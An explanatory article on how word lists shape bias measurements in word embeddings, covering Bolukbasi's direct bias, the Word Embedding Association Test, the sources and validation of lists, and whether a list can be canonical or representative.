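# Word lists in bias measurement: can a chosen set of words be defended as representative?

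## What word lists do in bias measurement

Language technology learns from large collections of text and picks up the associations in them, including associations with social groups. In news articles, for example, "nurse" may appear in similar contexts to "she", and "captain" in similar contexts to "he". Researchers cannot measure how "women" and "occupations" are associated directly, so they choose a word list to stand for each idea, such as "she", "mother" and "daughter" for women, and calculate how closely the words in the two lists are associated. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) found that every bias measurement method they surveyed relied on such lists, which they called "brittle but unavoidable".

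Most of the lists are short, often about eight words, but researchers use them to draw conclusions about whole collections of text or the systems trained on them. Those conclusions therefore depend heavily on what so few words can represent.

### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

The argument about word lists developed around word embeddings. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers (a vector). A program learns these numbers by analysing which words occur near each other in text, on the principle that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings.

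The simplest word vectors record how often every other word appears near a given word, say within four words on either side. In the Wikipedia counts in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice, so the vector for "cherry" on those three words is (442, 8, 2). The vector for "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670), and for "information" it is (5, 3982, 3325).

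Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, which stops a common word from scoring high merely because its counts are large. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the counts above, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

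Practical embeddings compress this information into a few hundred numbers, none of which has a label like "pie". The early bias studies mostly used word2vec vectors learned from Google News and GloVe vectors learned from a crawl of the web. Both are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence, so that vector combines all the word's senses.

The same cosine can mean different things in different embeddings. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, drew 2,000 vectors at random from each of several models. The average cosine between pairs was 0.192 in a GloVe embedding and 0.997 in GPT-2, an early language model. They then rescaled seven models so that the vectors spread equally in all directions, and ran ten standard bias tests on each. More than 30% of the seventy results gained or lost statistical significance, even though the word lists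 stayed the same.

### Direct bias

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced the first of the two measures behind the dispute in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They wanted a single direction in the embedding that runs from male to female, so that they could measure how far any word leans either way.

They began with ten base pairs of opposite words. Three are pairs of pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two are family words (mother–father and daughter–son) and one is a pair of names (Mary–John). The other four are woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy and female–male. For each pair, they subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The ten differences are not parallel, as they would be if the embedding represented gender as a single, separate component. Each pair has its own associations, and some gendered words have other senses ("man" is also a verb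 and an exclamation, and one can "grandfather" a regulation). Random variation in the word counts also adds noise.

To combine the ten differences into one direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took the first principal component of those differences, g, the single direction that accounts for as much of the spread as possible. In the Google News embedding, g accounted for most of the spread, far more than the next component. For ten random vectors, the share declined only gently from one component to the next. This is decent evidence that the ten pairs have something in common, but it doesn't establish whether ten other pairs would have yielded the same g.

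The last step needs a second list, N, of neutral words: words that in the researcher's judgment should have no association with either gender. Direct bias is the average size of their cosine with g:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × the sum of |cos(w, g)|^c over all words w in N

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At c = 1 each word counts in proportion to its lean, while at c = 0 any lean counts as a full 1. The vertical bars around the cosine remove its sign, so a word that leans female by 0.1 and one that leans male by 0.1 average to 0.1 instead of canceling out.

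Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) reported a direct bias of 0.08 for the Google News vectors, using c = 1 and a list of 327 occupations. They took this as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. But the embedding has 300 dimensions, and random vectors in that many dimensions would average about 0.046 against any fixed direction, so zero is not the natural point of comparison. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of several sizes on the same sample of Wikipedia. They found that direct bias fell towards zero as the number of dimensions rose, and that the number of dimensions affected the score more than the choice of text did.

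The list of base pairs determines the direction g, so changing one pair turns g slightly and changes the score of every word in the vocabulary. The neutral words are the ones being measured against g, so swapping one occupation for another shifts the average but leaves the remaining 326 scores as they were.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which does not use a gender direction. WEAT copies the design of the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that infers people's associations from how fast they react to pairings of words, but it uses cosines instead of reaction times. Caliskan and colleagues warn that WEAT results do not mean the same as those of the human test, because the "subjects" are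 words.

The test takes four lists: two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In one of the published tests X is a set of mathematical words (math, algebra, geometry, calculus, equations, computation, numbers, addition) and Y is a set of words for the arts (poetry, art, dance, literature, novel, symphony, drama, sculpture). A holds eight male words and B eight female ones. Each target word w gets an association score:

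s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

A positive score puts the word nearer to A, a negative one nearer to B. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

effect size = (mean score of the words in X − mean score of the words in Y) / (standard deviation of the scores of all the words in X and Y)

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) illustrates the calculation with a small example. X contains "he" and "man", Y contains "woman" and "she", and A and B each hold two stereotyped words. "He" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with those in B. Its score is the mean for A minus the mean for B, or 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. If "man" scores 0.3, "woman" −0.6 and "she" −0.3, the male words average 0.4 and the female words −0.45, a difference of 0.85.

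The remaining quantity, the standard deviation, can be calculated in two ways. The squared distances of the four scores from their common mean add up to 0.7875. Dividing that by four and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.444, and an effect size of 1.92. Dividing by three instead, as statisticians do when they treat the numbers as a sample from a larger set, gives 0.512 and an effect size of 1.66. The published formula doesn't specify which version to use. PsychWordVec's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT*, the manual page of a software package, uses the sample version and gives 1.055 for the test of mathematics and the arts, compared with the 1.06 that Caliskan and colleagues reported. The choice changes the result by about 3% with sixteen target words and by 13% with four.

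If all four scores were a tenth of their size, the effect size would still be 1.92, because the standard deviation would shrink along with the difference it divides. A large effect size therefore means that the scores of the two target sets hardly overlap, and it can arise even when each association is weak. The effect size cannot exceed 2 when the sets are of equal size and the population standard deviation is used.

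The attribute lists matter just as much, though they are less visible in the final number. Replacing the attribute word that has a cosine of 0.7 to "he" with one that has a cosine of 0.2 would lower the score for "he" from 0.5 to 0.25.

Caliskan and colleagues calculate a p-value for each test with a permutation test. They pool the target words, split them into two equal sets in every possible way, and count how often a new split gives a larger difference than the original. Sixteen words can be split in 12,870 ways. Every split uses the same sixteen words, so a small p-value is not evidence of how the test would turn out with eight different words for mathematics.

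Researchers still use WEAT and have extended it beyond the word embeddings it was designed for. Ono and colleagues list versions for sentences, images, speech and generated video. *BhashaKritika* (2025) uses WEAT to check synthetic training text in Indian languages for bias, with hand-picked lists of around 18 to 20 words for caste, religion and other dimensions. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) applies another earlier idea, the gender direction, to BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence.

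### Three roles and many names

Words have three roles in bias measurement. Group words, such as "she" and "he", represent the social groups being compared. Test words, such as occupations, school subjects or traits, are the words researchers test for association with those groups. Neutral words are test words that researchers judge should have no association with any group.

That judgment does not come from the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe words that "should be gender-neutral for the application in question". Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues also call the occupations and adjectives in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) neutral. Their measure averages the vectors for each group and compares how far the two averages lie from the neutral words. They found that an occupation's gender lean in the Google News vectors tracked the proportion of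 women working in it, with an r² of 0.46. "Neutral" thus describes how a word should behave, and an occupation word can deserve the label even when its use in the text and employment in that occupation are skewed by gender.

Published work uses the terms "target" and "attribute" inconsistently, which can confuse readers. Caliskan and colleagues treat first names as the targets and career and family words as the attributes in one test, but when they test mathematics against the arts, the gender words are the attributes. *WEFE*, by Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, presents a framework for comparing bias measures and always uses "target" for the social groups.

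| Work | Name for group words | Name for test or neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | gender pairs | gender neutral words |
| Caliskan and colleagues, names and careers | target words | attribute words |
| Caliskan and colleagues, mathematics and arts | attribute words | target words |
| Garg and colleagues | group words | neutral words |
| Badilla and colleagues | target words | attribute words |
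| Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak | protected words | attributes |
| Antoniak and Mimno | seeds | seeds |

A WEAT result depends on which word lists serve as targets and which as attributes, as well as on the words themselves. Swapping the two roles leaves the numerator of the effect size unchanged, because it compares the same four average cosines. The denominator does change, since it is the standard deviation of the target words' scores. The permutation test also depends on the roles, because it reshuffles only the targets. Anyone who reuses a published list therefore needs to know whether it served as targets or attributes.

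### What a list may claim to be

Caliskan and colleagues used more than one list for the same idea. Their male words in the mathematics test are male, man, boy, brother, he, him, his and son. In a companion test of science against the arts, they are brother, father, uncle, grandfather, son, he, his and him. The two lists share five of their eight words. The arts lists in the two tests differ by one word, and one has "Shakespeare" where the other has "sculpture". Caliskan and colleagues took both versions from earlier psychological studies, and both look reasonable. But the two male lists cannot both be the complete and correct list of male words, so it is fair to ask what they represent.

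One could claim that a word list is canonical, meaning that it is the one correct and complete set of words for its concept. A researcher who could defend that claim might report the result as the embedding's bias for that concept, without allowing for the choice of words. The claim is somewhat plausible for a small closed class such as the English pronouns "he", "him", "his" and "himself", but hardly plausible for "the arts".

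A list may also be a sample from a larger population of words. The result then estimates what the whole population would show, and the researcher may generalise to untested words, with a margin of error, if the listed words were chosen in a way that supports the inference. Mirzaev and colleagues started the dispute by proposing that a list be treated as a sample if its makers cannot defend it as canonical.

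Alternatively, the list may be a stipulation, a decision that "association with the arts" means association with these eight words. The list then cannot be incomplete, and the choice of words adds no sampling error. However, the conclusion covers only those words, and two teams with different lists have measured different things even if they use the same name for both. Badilla and colleagues come close to this view when they call constructing either kind of list "a subjective procedure", though they do not draw the conclusion.

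Researchers do not always settle on one of these readings. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), a study of historical Japanese text, defines a gender stereotype through the associations of words for home, work and politics, and calculates it from fixed lists with a WEAT-style score. Because such scores are sensitive to which words are listed, the study also repeatedly redraws the words at random to see how much the result changes. This makes sense if the words are examples of something larger, but if they define the stereotype, it is hard to see what the redrawn lists could be used to estimate. Researchers who treat the words as examples have to say what they are examples of and how they came to represent it.

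## Deciding which words a list should stand for

A list of examples has to stand for a population, which is all the words to which the researcher wants the result to apply. The label "occupations" only partly defines one. The 327 occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues used include "saint" and "drug addict", as Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*. Someone who wants a result about paid work would drop both, while someone studying how news articles describe people might keep them and add "neighbour" and "suspect". The researcher also has to decide which language and period the result covers, whether phrases such as "interior designer" count, and whether a common word should weigh more than a rare one. Without those decisions, nobody can say that a word is missing from the list or doesn't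 belong on it.

### Definition, stereotype and neutrality

"Mother" is gendered by definition because being female is part of its meaning. "Sewing" is gendered by stereotype, since many people associate it with women even though its meaning doesn't depend on who does it. A neutral word should have no association with either gender.

A word can be both stereotyped and neutral, because people can hold a stereotype about a word that a researcher thinks should be neutral. "Nurse" is both, which makes it a useful test word. If "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", that counts as bias, whereas the same result for "mother" would not. Bolukbasi and colleagues treat every word as neutral unless it is gendered by definition, which puts "sewing" and "football" in the same class as "shoes".

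The gender direction in an embedding can show that a word leans female or male, but it is little help in telling whether the word is gendered by definition or by stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words of both kinds and kept the 50 female and 50 male words suggested most often for each. The pronoun closer to the word in the embedding, "she" or "he", matched the gender the workers had given for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotyped ones.

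Some words are hard to sort as gender-specific or gender-neutral, even by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "beard" mostly concerns men, but some women have beards. "Rabbi" has long suggested a man, but Reform Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis. "Nursing" can mean the profession, which is open to anyone, or breastfeeding, which in their account only women do. A static embedding gives both senses a single vector, so neither label fits. The researcher can leave the word out or accept that part of its association with women comes from breastfeeding.

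They classed a word as neutral when in doubt. They had web search in mind and wanted a strict definition of gendered words, so they treated clothing words such as "vest" as neutral. Yet their hand-picked list of 218 gender-specific words includes "beard" and "estrogen", even though they mention that men have small amounts of the hormone. The list omits "rabbi" and "nursing". One could defend treating "beard" and "rabbi" differently, since a beard is a bodily trait and a rabbi holds an office that institutions can open to women, but that defense depends on a second rule, which has to be stated.

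Bodily words raise a broader disagreement. "Testosterone" is also among the 218 words, so its closeness to "he" would need no explanation. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) treats sex characteristics and gender identity as separate, and studies the association between them by measuring how likely a language model is to continue "The person who has testosterone is" with different words for gender identity. Group lists can contain the same ambiguity. The main list in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) has 21 words for each gender, and the female half includes "pregnant", which has no male counterpart. The word belongs there if the population is words associated with female bodies, but less clearly if it is words that mean "woman".

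### Why usage cannot settle neutrality

Facts matter to these decisions. For example, the existence of female rabbis counts against calling "rabbi" male by definition. But deciding how many exceptions are enough, and whether they matter for the purpose at hand, requires a judgment about how a word should behave.

If a researcher tried to avoid that judgment by calling a word neutral only when its vector was equally close to "she" and "he", the list would lose "nurse" and every other occupation closer to one pronoun than the other. The direct bias of the remaining words would then be close to zero for any text, because the procedure would have removed all the evidence of bias.

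Employment figures have a similar problem. Garg and colleagues found that the gender lean of occupation words matches women's share of those jobs, which is evidence that the text reflects the workforce. But the match doesn't show whether a search engine should rank John's page above Mary's when someone searches for a computer science student, an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues. They concede that gender associations might carry useful statistics in some applications, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality because software can amplify stereotypes. A list of neutral words needs a stated purpose, because their reason is a good one for someone building a search engine but has little force for a historian who only wants to describe old newspapers.

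### When a complete list is possible

A closed class of words, such as personal pronouns, has few members and seldom gains new ones, while speakers freely add words to an open class. *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* (2025) says that English canonically has only two third-person singular pronouns for people, "he" and "she". Together with their other forms, they make eight words: he, him, his, himself, she, her, hers and herself. Even this complete list leaves a choice of base pairs, since "her" corresponds to "him" in some sentences and "his" in others.

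Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, argue that pronouns are now an open class. They list singular "they", newly coined pronouns such as "xe" and "ze", and sets that people derive from nouns, such as star/starself. To look for these in use, they searched about 127 million lines of Reddit text from 2010 to 2021 for words ending in "-self" or "-selves", leaving out familiar forms such as "yourself". They found 9,075 different forms and 74,768 mentions, though many were false matches, such as the Buddhist term "non-self". "Themself" accounted for 24,697 of the mentions and "xemself" for 24, and most forms appeared only once.

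The new forms are thus varied but rare, although this search would miss anyone who wrote "xe" but never "xemself". A researcher can still defend the eight words as the complete set of traditional gendered pronouns in English. But people also use other pronouns to express gender, and a measure that relies on these eight leaves out people who use neither "he" nor "she".

Occupation words are an open class, but national statistics offices publish official classifications of occupations. A researcher can use such a classification as a sampling frame, a list of the population to be sampled, and either include every entry or draw some at random and report each entry's chance of selection. The official categories also allow the words to be compared with employment data. However, a classification lists jobs, and the researcher still has to choose words for them. An official title may be a long phrase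 that newspapers seldom print, and one entry may cover several everyday words. The list is therefore complete only relative to one edition of the classification and one way of turning its entries into words.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary

A researcher can also avoid picking test words by scoring all of them. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) took this approach to test whether abstract concepts lean male. It compared the gender lean of 103,428 English words and phrases in 12 language models with people's ratings of how concrete each term is. The correlation between a masculine lean and concreteness was negative in every model and averaged −0.174. Abstract terms lean male, but only weakly, because a correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the variation.

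With this many terms, nobody can object that the researchers chose eight convenient examples. They could also check for exceptions across subject areas, which a short list would not allow. They sorted single words into 35 areas, and in 33 of them the most abstract third of the words leaned more male than the most concrete third.

Using a "whole" vocabulary still requires several judgments. The gender direction rests on five base pairs: man–woman, him–her, he–she, male–female and boy–girl. The vocabulary itself consists of terms for which earlier researchers had collected concreteness ratings. The average correlation was −0.085 for single words and −0.252 for phrases, so a collection with fewer phrases would have given a weaker overall figure. For the comparison by subject area, Guilbeault and Desikan also removed function words, nouns for people and gendered words such as "waitress", so they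 had to decide which words are gendered by definition, as the maker of a short list does.

Word frequency is another complication, because a large vocabulary mixes very common words with very rare ones. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) used the male and female words from WEAT to score words in a GloVe embedding. Roughly the 3,000 most common words tended to lean male, while rarer words leaned female on average. A pattern across the vocabulary could therefore partly reflect word frequency. When Guilbeault and Desikan adjusted for frequency, their result for single words hardly changed, but their result for phrases weakened from −0.252 to −0.146.

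### When no complete list exists

There is no complete list of unpleasant words against which to check a shorter one. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) compared 17 sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words marked as positive or negative. Their bias scores had an average correlation of 0.84, which is decent evidence that the lexicons measure something in common. But on religion, the 50-word list from WEAT suggested a bias against faith, while most of the others showed a mild bias against the lack of it. The larger lexicons may well be the better guide here, but according to the study, even a very large lexicon may not be enough on its own.

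Making a list longer can also change what it stands for. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) kept the target words from WEAT but replaced the short attribute lists with larger categories from LIWC, a dictionary for psychological text analysis. LIWC's "work" category replaced the "career" list. The two concepts overlap, but someone with a night job may not think of it as a career. The longer list covers "work" more fully, but it is not a more complete list for "career".

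For stereotyped traits, the boundary depends on whose stereotypes the researcher means. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only crowd workers in the United States, partly because gender associations vary by culture and person. A researcher could define the population as every trait that at least half of American adults call feminine. That definition is clear, but nobody could list the traits without running a survey, and the researcher would still have to choose the country and the cut-off. It is also debatable whether an open set like this forms a population at all.

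### How translation changes the population

Chen and colleagues rebuilt Bolukbasi and colleagues' word lists for Wikipedia in nine languages, including English, and had to drop six of the ten base pairs. "She" and "he" are the same word in Farsi, Urdu and Wolof, and the German "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you". In French and Spanish, the gender of a possessive depends on the thing owned, so "her" and "his" don't work as a pair. "Mary" and "John" have no obvious equivalents in many places. Chen and colleagues added queen–king, wife–husband and madam–sir, for a total of seven pairs.

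Chen and colleagues also cut the 327 occupations to 32, mainly to make translating and checking them manageable. They left out "bartender", for instance, because the job is illegal in some countries. On English Wikipedia, scores from the new lists did not differ significantly from scores from the original lists. They found this encouraging, but with only 32 occupations, a test could easily miss a real difference.

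Grammatical gender also complicates the choice, because many occupations have separate masculine and feminine words. Spanish uses "escritor" for a male writer and "escritora" for a female one, though "periodista" (journalist) covers both. In German Wikipedia, the masculine word for scientist, "Wissenschaftler", had a slight male lean of −0.06, and the feminine "Wissenschaftlerin" had a strong female lean of 0.32. Their plain average is 0.13, which makes the occupation look female. But the masculine form appears 32,467 times and the feminine one 1,354 times, and the average weighted by those counts is −0.04. The sign depends on whether the population is the set of word forms or all their occurrences in the text.

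Grammar can affect words for objects too. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) used WEAT to compare the association of men with careers and women with family against the association of male and female words with nouns of matching grammatical gender. It found that the grammatical association was stronger. In a language with grammatical gender, a noun may therefore lie close to male words without any stereotype being involved.

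When Guilbeault and Desikan repeated their study in Dutch, the choice of word pairs reversed the result. With five pairs that included no pronouns, such as the Dutch words for father–mother and boy–girl, the correlation between masculine lean and concreteness was −0.268. With direct translations of their English pairs, it was +0.217. They blame the pronouns, since "zij" means both "she" and "they" and "haar" means both "her" and "hair". That is probably only part of the explanation, because the pair man–vrouw (man–woman), which looks unambiguous, also gave a positive correlation on its own. In Estonian, they could not use pronouns at all, because one pronoun means both "he" and "she".

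The case for a canonical list thus varies with the kind of word and, often, with the language:

| Kind of list | Is a canonical version defensible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | Yes, for the traditional forms of one language | English has eight, which anyone can check; newer pronouns fall outside the list |
| Words gendered by definition | Only for a core | "Mother" is clear, but "beard" and "testosterone" depend on further rules |
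| Occupations | Yes, relative to one official classification | The classification fixes the jobs, though the researcher still chooses words for them |
| Neutral words | Only for a stated purpose | The list expresses a judgment about how words should behave |
| Unpleasant words, career words and stereotyped traits | No | Speakers can keep adding words, and no agreed boundary says where to stop |

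## Choosing words by hand, from dictionaries and from earlier studies

Where no complete list exists, researchers have to choose words and justify the choice, usually by citing a source such as a dictionary, a census or an earlier experiment. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and identified seven kinds of source.

| Source | Papers | What it offers | Main risk |
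|---|---|---|---|
| The text under study | 7 | Words that are common in that text | Unsuitable words, unless someone checks the results by hand |
| Earlier bias studies | 7 | Words that other researchers have tried on many texts | A different frequency or meaning in the new text |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Earlier validation, and results to replicate | Validation that may not apply to the new use |
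| The researchers' own selection | 5 | High precision | The researchers' own social biases |
| Dictionaries and other lexical resources | 3 | Earlier rounds of checking | A poor fit with a new subject area |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Current associations and stereotypes | Little control over who takes part, and stereotypes built into the list |
| Government population data | 2 | Names and occupations linked to particular groups | A focus on the United States, and crude categories |

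The counts add up to 32 because some papers used several sources. Hand selection is more common than the count of five papers suggests, since researchers often prune a list by hand even when the words come from elsewhere. The most copied lists were those of Bolukbasi and colleagues and Caliskan and colleagues. Several papers may therefore depend on a single original choice, so re-use provides less support than the number of papers suggests.

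Even government data, which may look like the most objective source, can produce poor word lists. Garg and colleagues built lists of Black and white surnames from US census data. Each list has 20 names, and they differ only in that one has "Howard" where the other has "Nelson". Even if the census records surnames accurately, these lists barely distinguish the groups because Black and white Americans share so many surnames, as Garg and colleagues noted.

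Having crowd workers check a word list doesn't remove every problem either. Crowd workers checked the lists in Empath, a text-analysis tool, yet its list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum". Anyone who used that list to test whether text associates women with housework would partly be comparing words for women with other words for women. Antoniak and Mimno accept that a researcher might include such words to capture a particular stereotype, but they want that to be a conscious decision.

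Sometimes it is hard even to find out which words are on a list. Antoniak and Mimno came across lists buried in program code, projects whose documents contradicted each other, and one paper whose full list they never found.

### Searching a dictionary

Bolukbasi and colleagues described their dictionary search in enough detail for others to examine it. They wanted to remove gender associations from neutral words, so they had to label every word in the embedding as gender-specific or neutral. Since far fewer words are gender-specific, they listed those and counted the rest as neutral.

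They began with the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News embedding and kept the lower-case words and short phrases, which left 26,377. They looked these up in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, and kept any word whose definition contained one of 14 terms: female, male, woman, man, girl, boy, sister, brother, daughter, son, grandmother, grandfather, wife or husband. If a word had several senses, they used only the most common one. The search returned hundreds of words, and they picked out by hand the 218 they considered clearly gender-specific.

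The hand check was necessary because a definition can mention gender even when the word itself isn't gendered. WordNet defines "mating" as "the act of pairing a male and female for reproductive purposes", but "mating" doesn't refer to either sex in particular. The search can also miss words. WordNet covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so the pronouns on the final list, such as "his" and "him", were presumably added some other way.

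The 218 words include "deer" and "lion", although each names a species. Their definitions probably mention the male's antlers or mane, and they were not removed in the hand check. "Actress", "waitress" and "heroine" are also on the list, but "actor", "waiter" and "hero" are not. Leaving out "actor" is defensible because people use it for women too, but it then counts as a neutral word, so any male lean it has counts as bias.

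Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that their selection was subjective, and recommend adapting it to each application. A researcher who copies their list of 218 words to study novels or court records relies on choices made for web search.

### Why 99% accuracy says little

The full Google News embedding has three million entries, too many to check by hand. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a program that learned to separate the 218 words from the rest of the 26,377 by their vectors. They ran it on the remaining entries, and it labelled another 6,231 as gender-specific, for a total of 6,449. They treated all other entries as neutral.

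They tested the classifier by cross-validation, training it on nine tenths of the 26,377 words, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every word had been in a test set. Its accuracy was well over 99%. But the 218 gender-specific words make up only 0.8% of the vocabulary, so a program that called every word neutral would be right 99.2% of the time.

The F-score is more informative because it ignores the neutral words that the program labels correctly. It combines precision (P), the share of the words labelled gender-specific that really are, with recall (R), the share of the gender-specific words that the program finds:

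F = 2PR / (P + R)

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported an F-score of 0.627 ± 0.102, where a perfect classifier scores 1 and one that finds no gender-specific words scores 0. If precision and recall were equal, the classifier would find about 137 of the 218 words, miss 81 and wrongly label 81 others as gender-specific. Even with those 162 mistakes, its accuracy would be 99.4%.

They also reported a balanced accuracy of 95%, which gives the gendered and neutral groups equal weight. A classifier with that score can still produce a poor list. If it got 5% of each group wrong, it would find 207 of the gendered words but also wrongly label about 1,300 neutral words as gender-specific, more than six for every correct one.

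All of these scores assume the hand-picked list is correct, so they can't show whether "deer" belongs on it. They also come from the 26,377 fairly common words used to train the classifier. The other entries include rare words, names, long phrases and words with capital letters or digits, and the classifier may well do worse on those. Any gendered word it misses counts as neutral, even though nobody has judged it to be.

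### Tracing a borrowed list

Researchers who borrow their word lists leave some of these decisions to someone else. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), an early draft of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan wrote that they had never invented their "own basket of words". They took every list from the study they were replicating, and described this as a way to ensure impartiality.

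This argument from precedent has some force. Psychologists chose the words years earlier to test people, so nobody could have picked them to produce a particular result in a word embedding. But the words could still be unrepresentative, depending on how the psychologists chose them.

WEAT's 25 pleasant words include "caress", "sunrise" and "diploma", and its 25 unpleasant words include "vomit", "jail" and "poverty". Both lists come from the original paper on the Implicit Association Test, by Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. They selected the words from ratings published in Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji (1986), *Words high and low in pleasantness*.

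Bellezza and colleagues picked 1,545 words from a 1944 word list that they judged likely to be pleasant or unpleasant for many people. College students then rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (very unpleasant) to 5 (very pleasant), with 26 to 33 students per word. The researchers kept only the most extremely rated word from families such as "addict", "addicted" and "addiction". They then kept the 129 words that averaged above 4.25 and the 145 that averaged below 2.00.

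They added 125 nouns from an earlier study so that raters wouldn't assume every word had to be pleasant or unpleasant, and had another 76 students rate all 399 words. Men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.99, although women tended to give more extreme ratings.

The ratings are good evidence that these students found "vomit" unpleasant and "sunrise" pleasant. But three psychologists first chose by hand which words to rate, and there are no ratings for the words they left out. The cut-offs also removed mildly pleasant and mildly unpleasant words, so the list represents strong feelings better than it represents pleasantness in general.

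Greenwald and colleagues took many of the words in their lists of flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons from category lists that Battig and Montague published in 1969, and added others themselves. They kept words they judged familiar to their student participants and easy to classify, so these lists also depend on hand selection.

The 1986 ratings are still available in Cultural Cartography's *bgb pleasantness*, which offers all 399 words as a dataset for text analysis. But researchers can now choose pleasant words from a much larger set. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, published ratings for nearly 14,000 dictionary words, whereas most earlier research had used a collection of 1,034.

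### What validation on people carries over

In the Implicit Association Test, participants sort words by pressing one of two keys as quickly as they can. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant ones. In another, the pairings are swapped. If participants are faster in the first round, researchers infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. A word suits this test if people can quickly tell which category it belongs to.

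That is useful evidence for WEAT as well, since it shows that people recognise the words as members of their categories. Researchers can also compare the human results with the results from text. But a word that people can sort easily may still have a misleading vector. The category names stay on the screen during the test, so a participant choosing between flowers and insects will read "cricket" as an insect. In a static embedding, the vector for "cricket" also reflects the sport, and the vector for "rose" also reflects the past tense of "rise".

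Greenwald and colleagues gave half of their participants five words per category and the other half 25, and the results did not differ substantially. This is probably because someone who reads "tulip" in the Implicit Association Test thinks of flowers in general. WEAT uses only the vectors of the listed words, so the finding doesn't show that five words would work as well as 25 in an embedding.

People easily recognise words such as "jail" and "poverty" as unpleasant, but in text these words can reflect a group's circumstances as well as attitudes towards it. If newspapers often report on poverty among Black Americans, typically Black names may end up close to "poverty" even when the writers express no dislike.

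One of WEAT's comparisons suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Caliskan and colleagues tested names from a well-known study of job applications with two sets of pleasant and unpleasant words. With the original 25-word lists, typically white names were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. The effect size was 1.28 with eight-word lists from a later psychological study, whose unpleasant words were agony, terrible, horrible, nasty, evil, war, awful and failure. The association remained strong without "jail" or "poverty", though the two sets also differ in length and in their pleasant words.

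Borrowed lists sometimes have to be changed before they can be used on text. The original race test had 50 typically Black names and 50 typically white ones. Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 of the Black names because they were too rare in the text, then removed 18 white names at random to keep the lists equal. The remaining Black names are therefore the more common ones, while the remaining white names are a random subset. Psychologists had tested people with the longer lists, so their validation doesn't fully cover the shorter ones.

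### How little people's word lists overlap

A researcher who has no list to borrow may try to think of suitable words. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested how consistently people do this. They asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a highly selective college, to imagine 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare" and list keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare, the US health insurance reform, but not unrelated ones. Participants could look at a sample of the posts but not at any other source. The researchers then repeated the exercise for the Boston Marathon bombings.

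The median participant listed eight words for Obamacare and seven for the bombings, and no two participants produced the same list. Together they listed 149 different words for Obamacare, 66% of which were each listed by only one person. For the bombings, the figure was 59%.

Even so, the participants apparently shared a core of obvious words, and each added a few that nobody else thought of. If they listed about eight words each for Obamacare, they gave roughly 344 answers. About 98 of those were words that only one person mentioned, so the other 51 words came up nearly five times each on average.

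The differences still affected the results. King and colleagues used each person's list for the bombings to retrieve posts and scored them by counting positive and negative words. Some lists made the public reaction look extremely negative, while others picked up posts about heroism and community spirit, which made it look fairly positive.

The experiment is a reason for caution with open-ended concepts such as "career" or "the arts", for which one person's eight words may differ considerably from another's. But the 66% figure shouldn't be applied directly to bias lists, because finding posts is a different task from measuring bias, and a news event has less definite boundaries than, say, words for female relatives.

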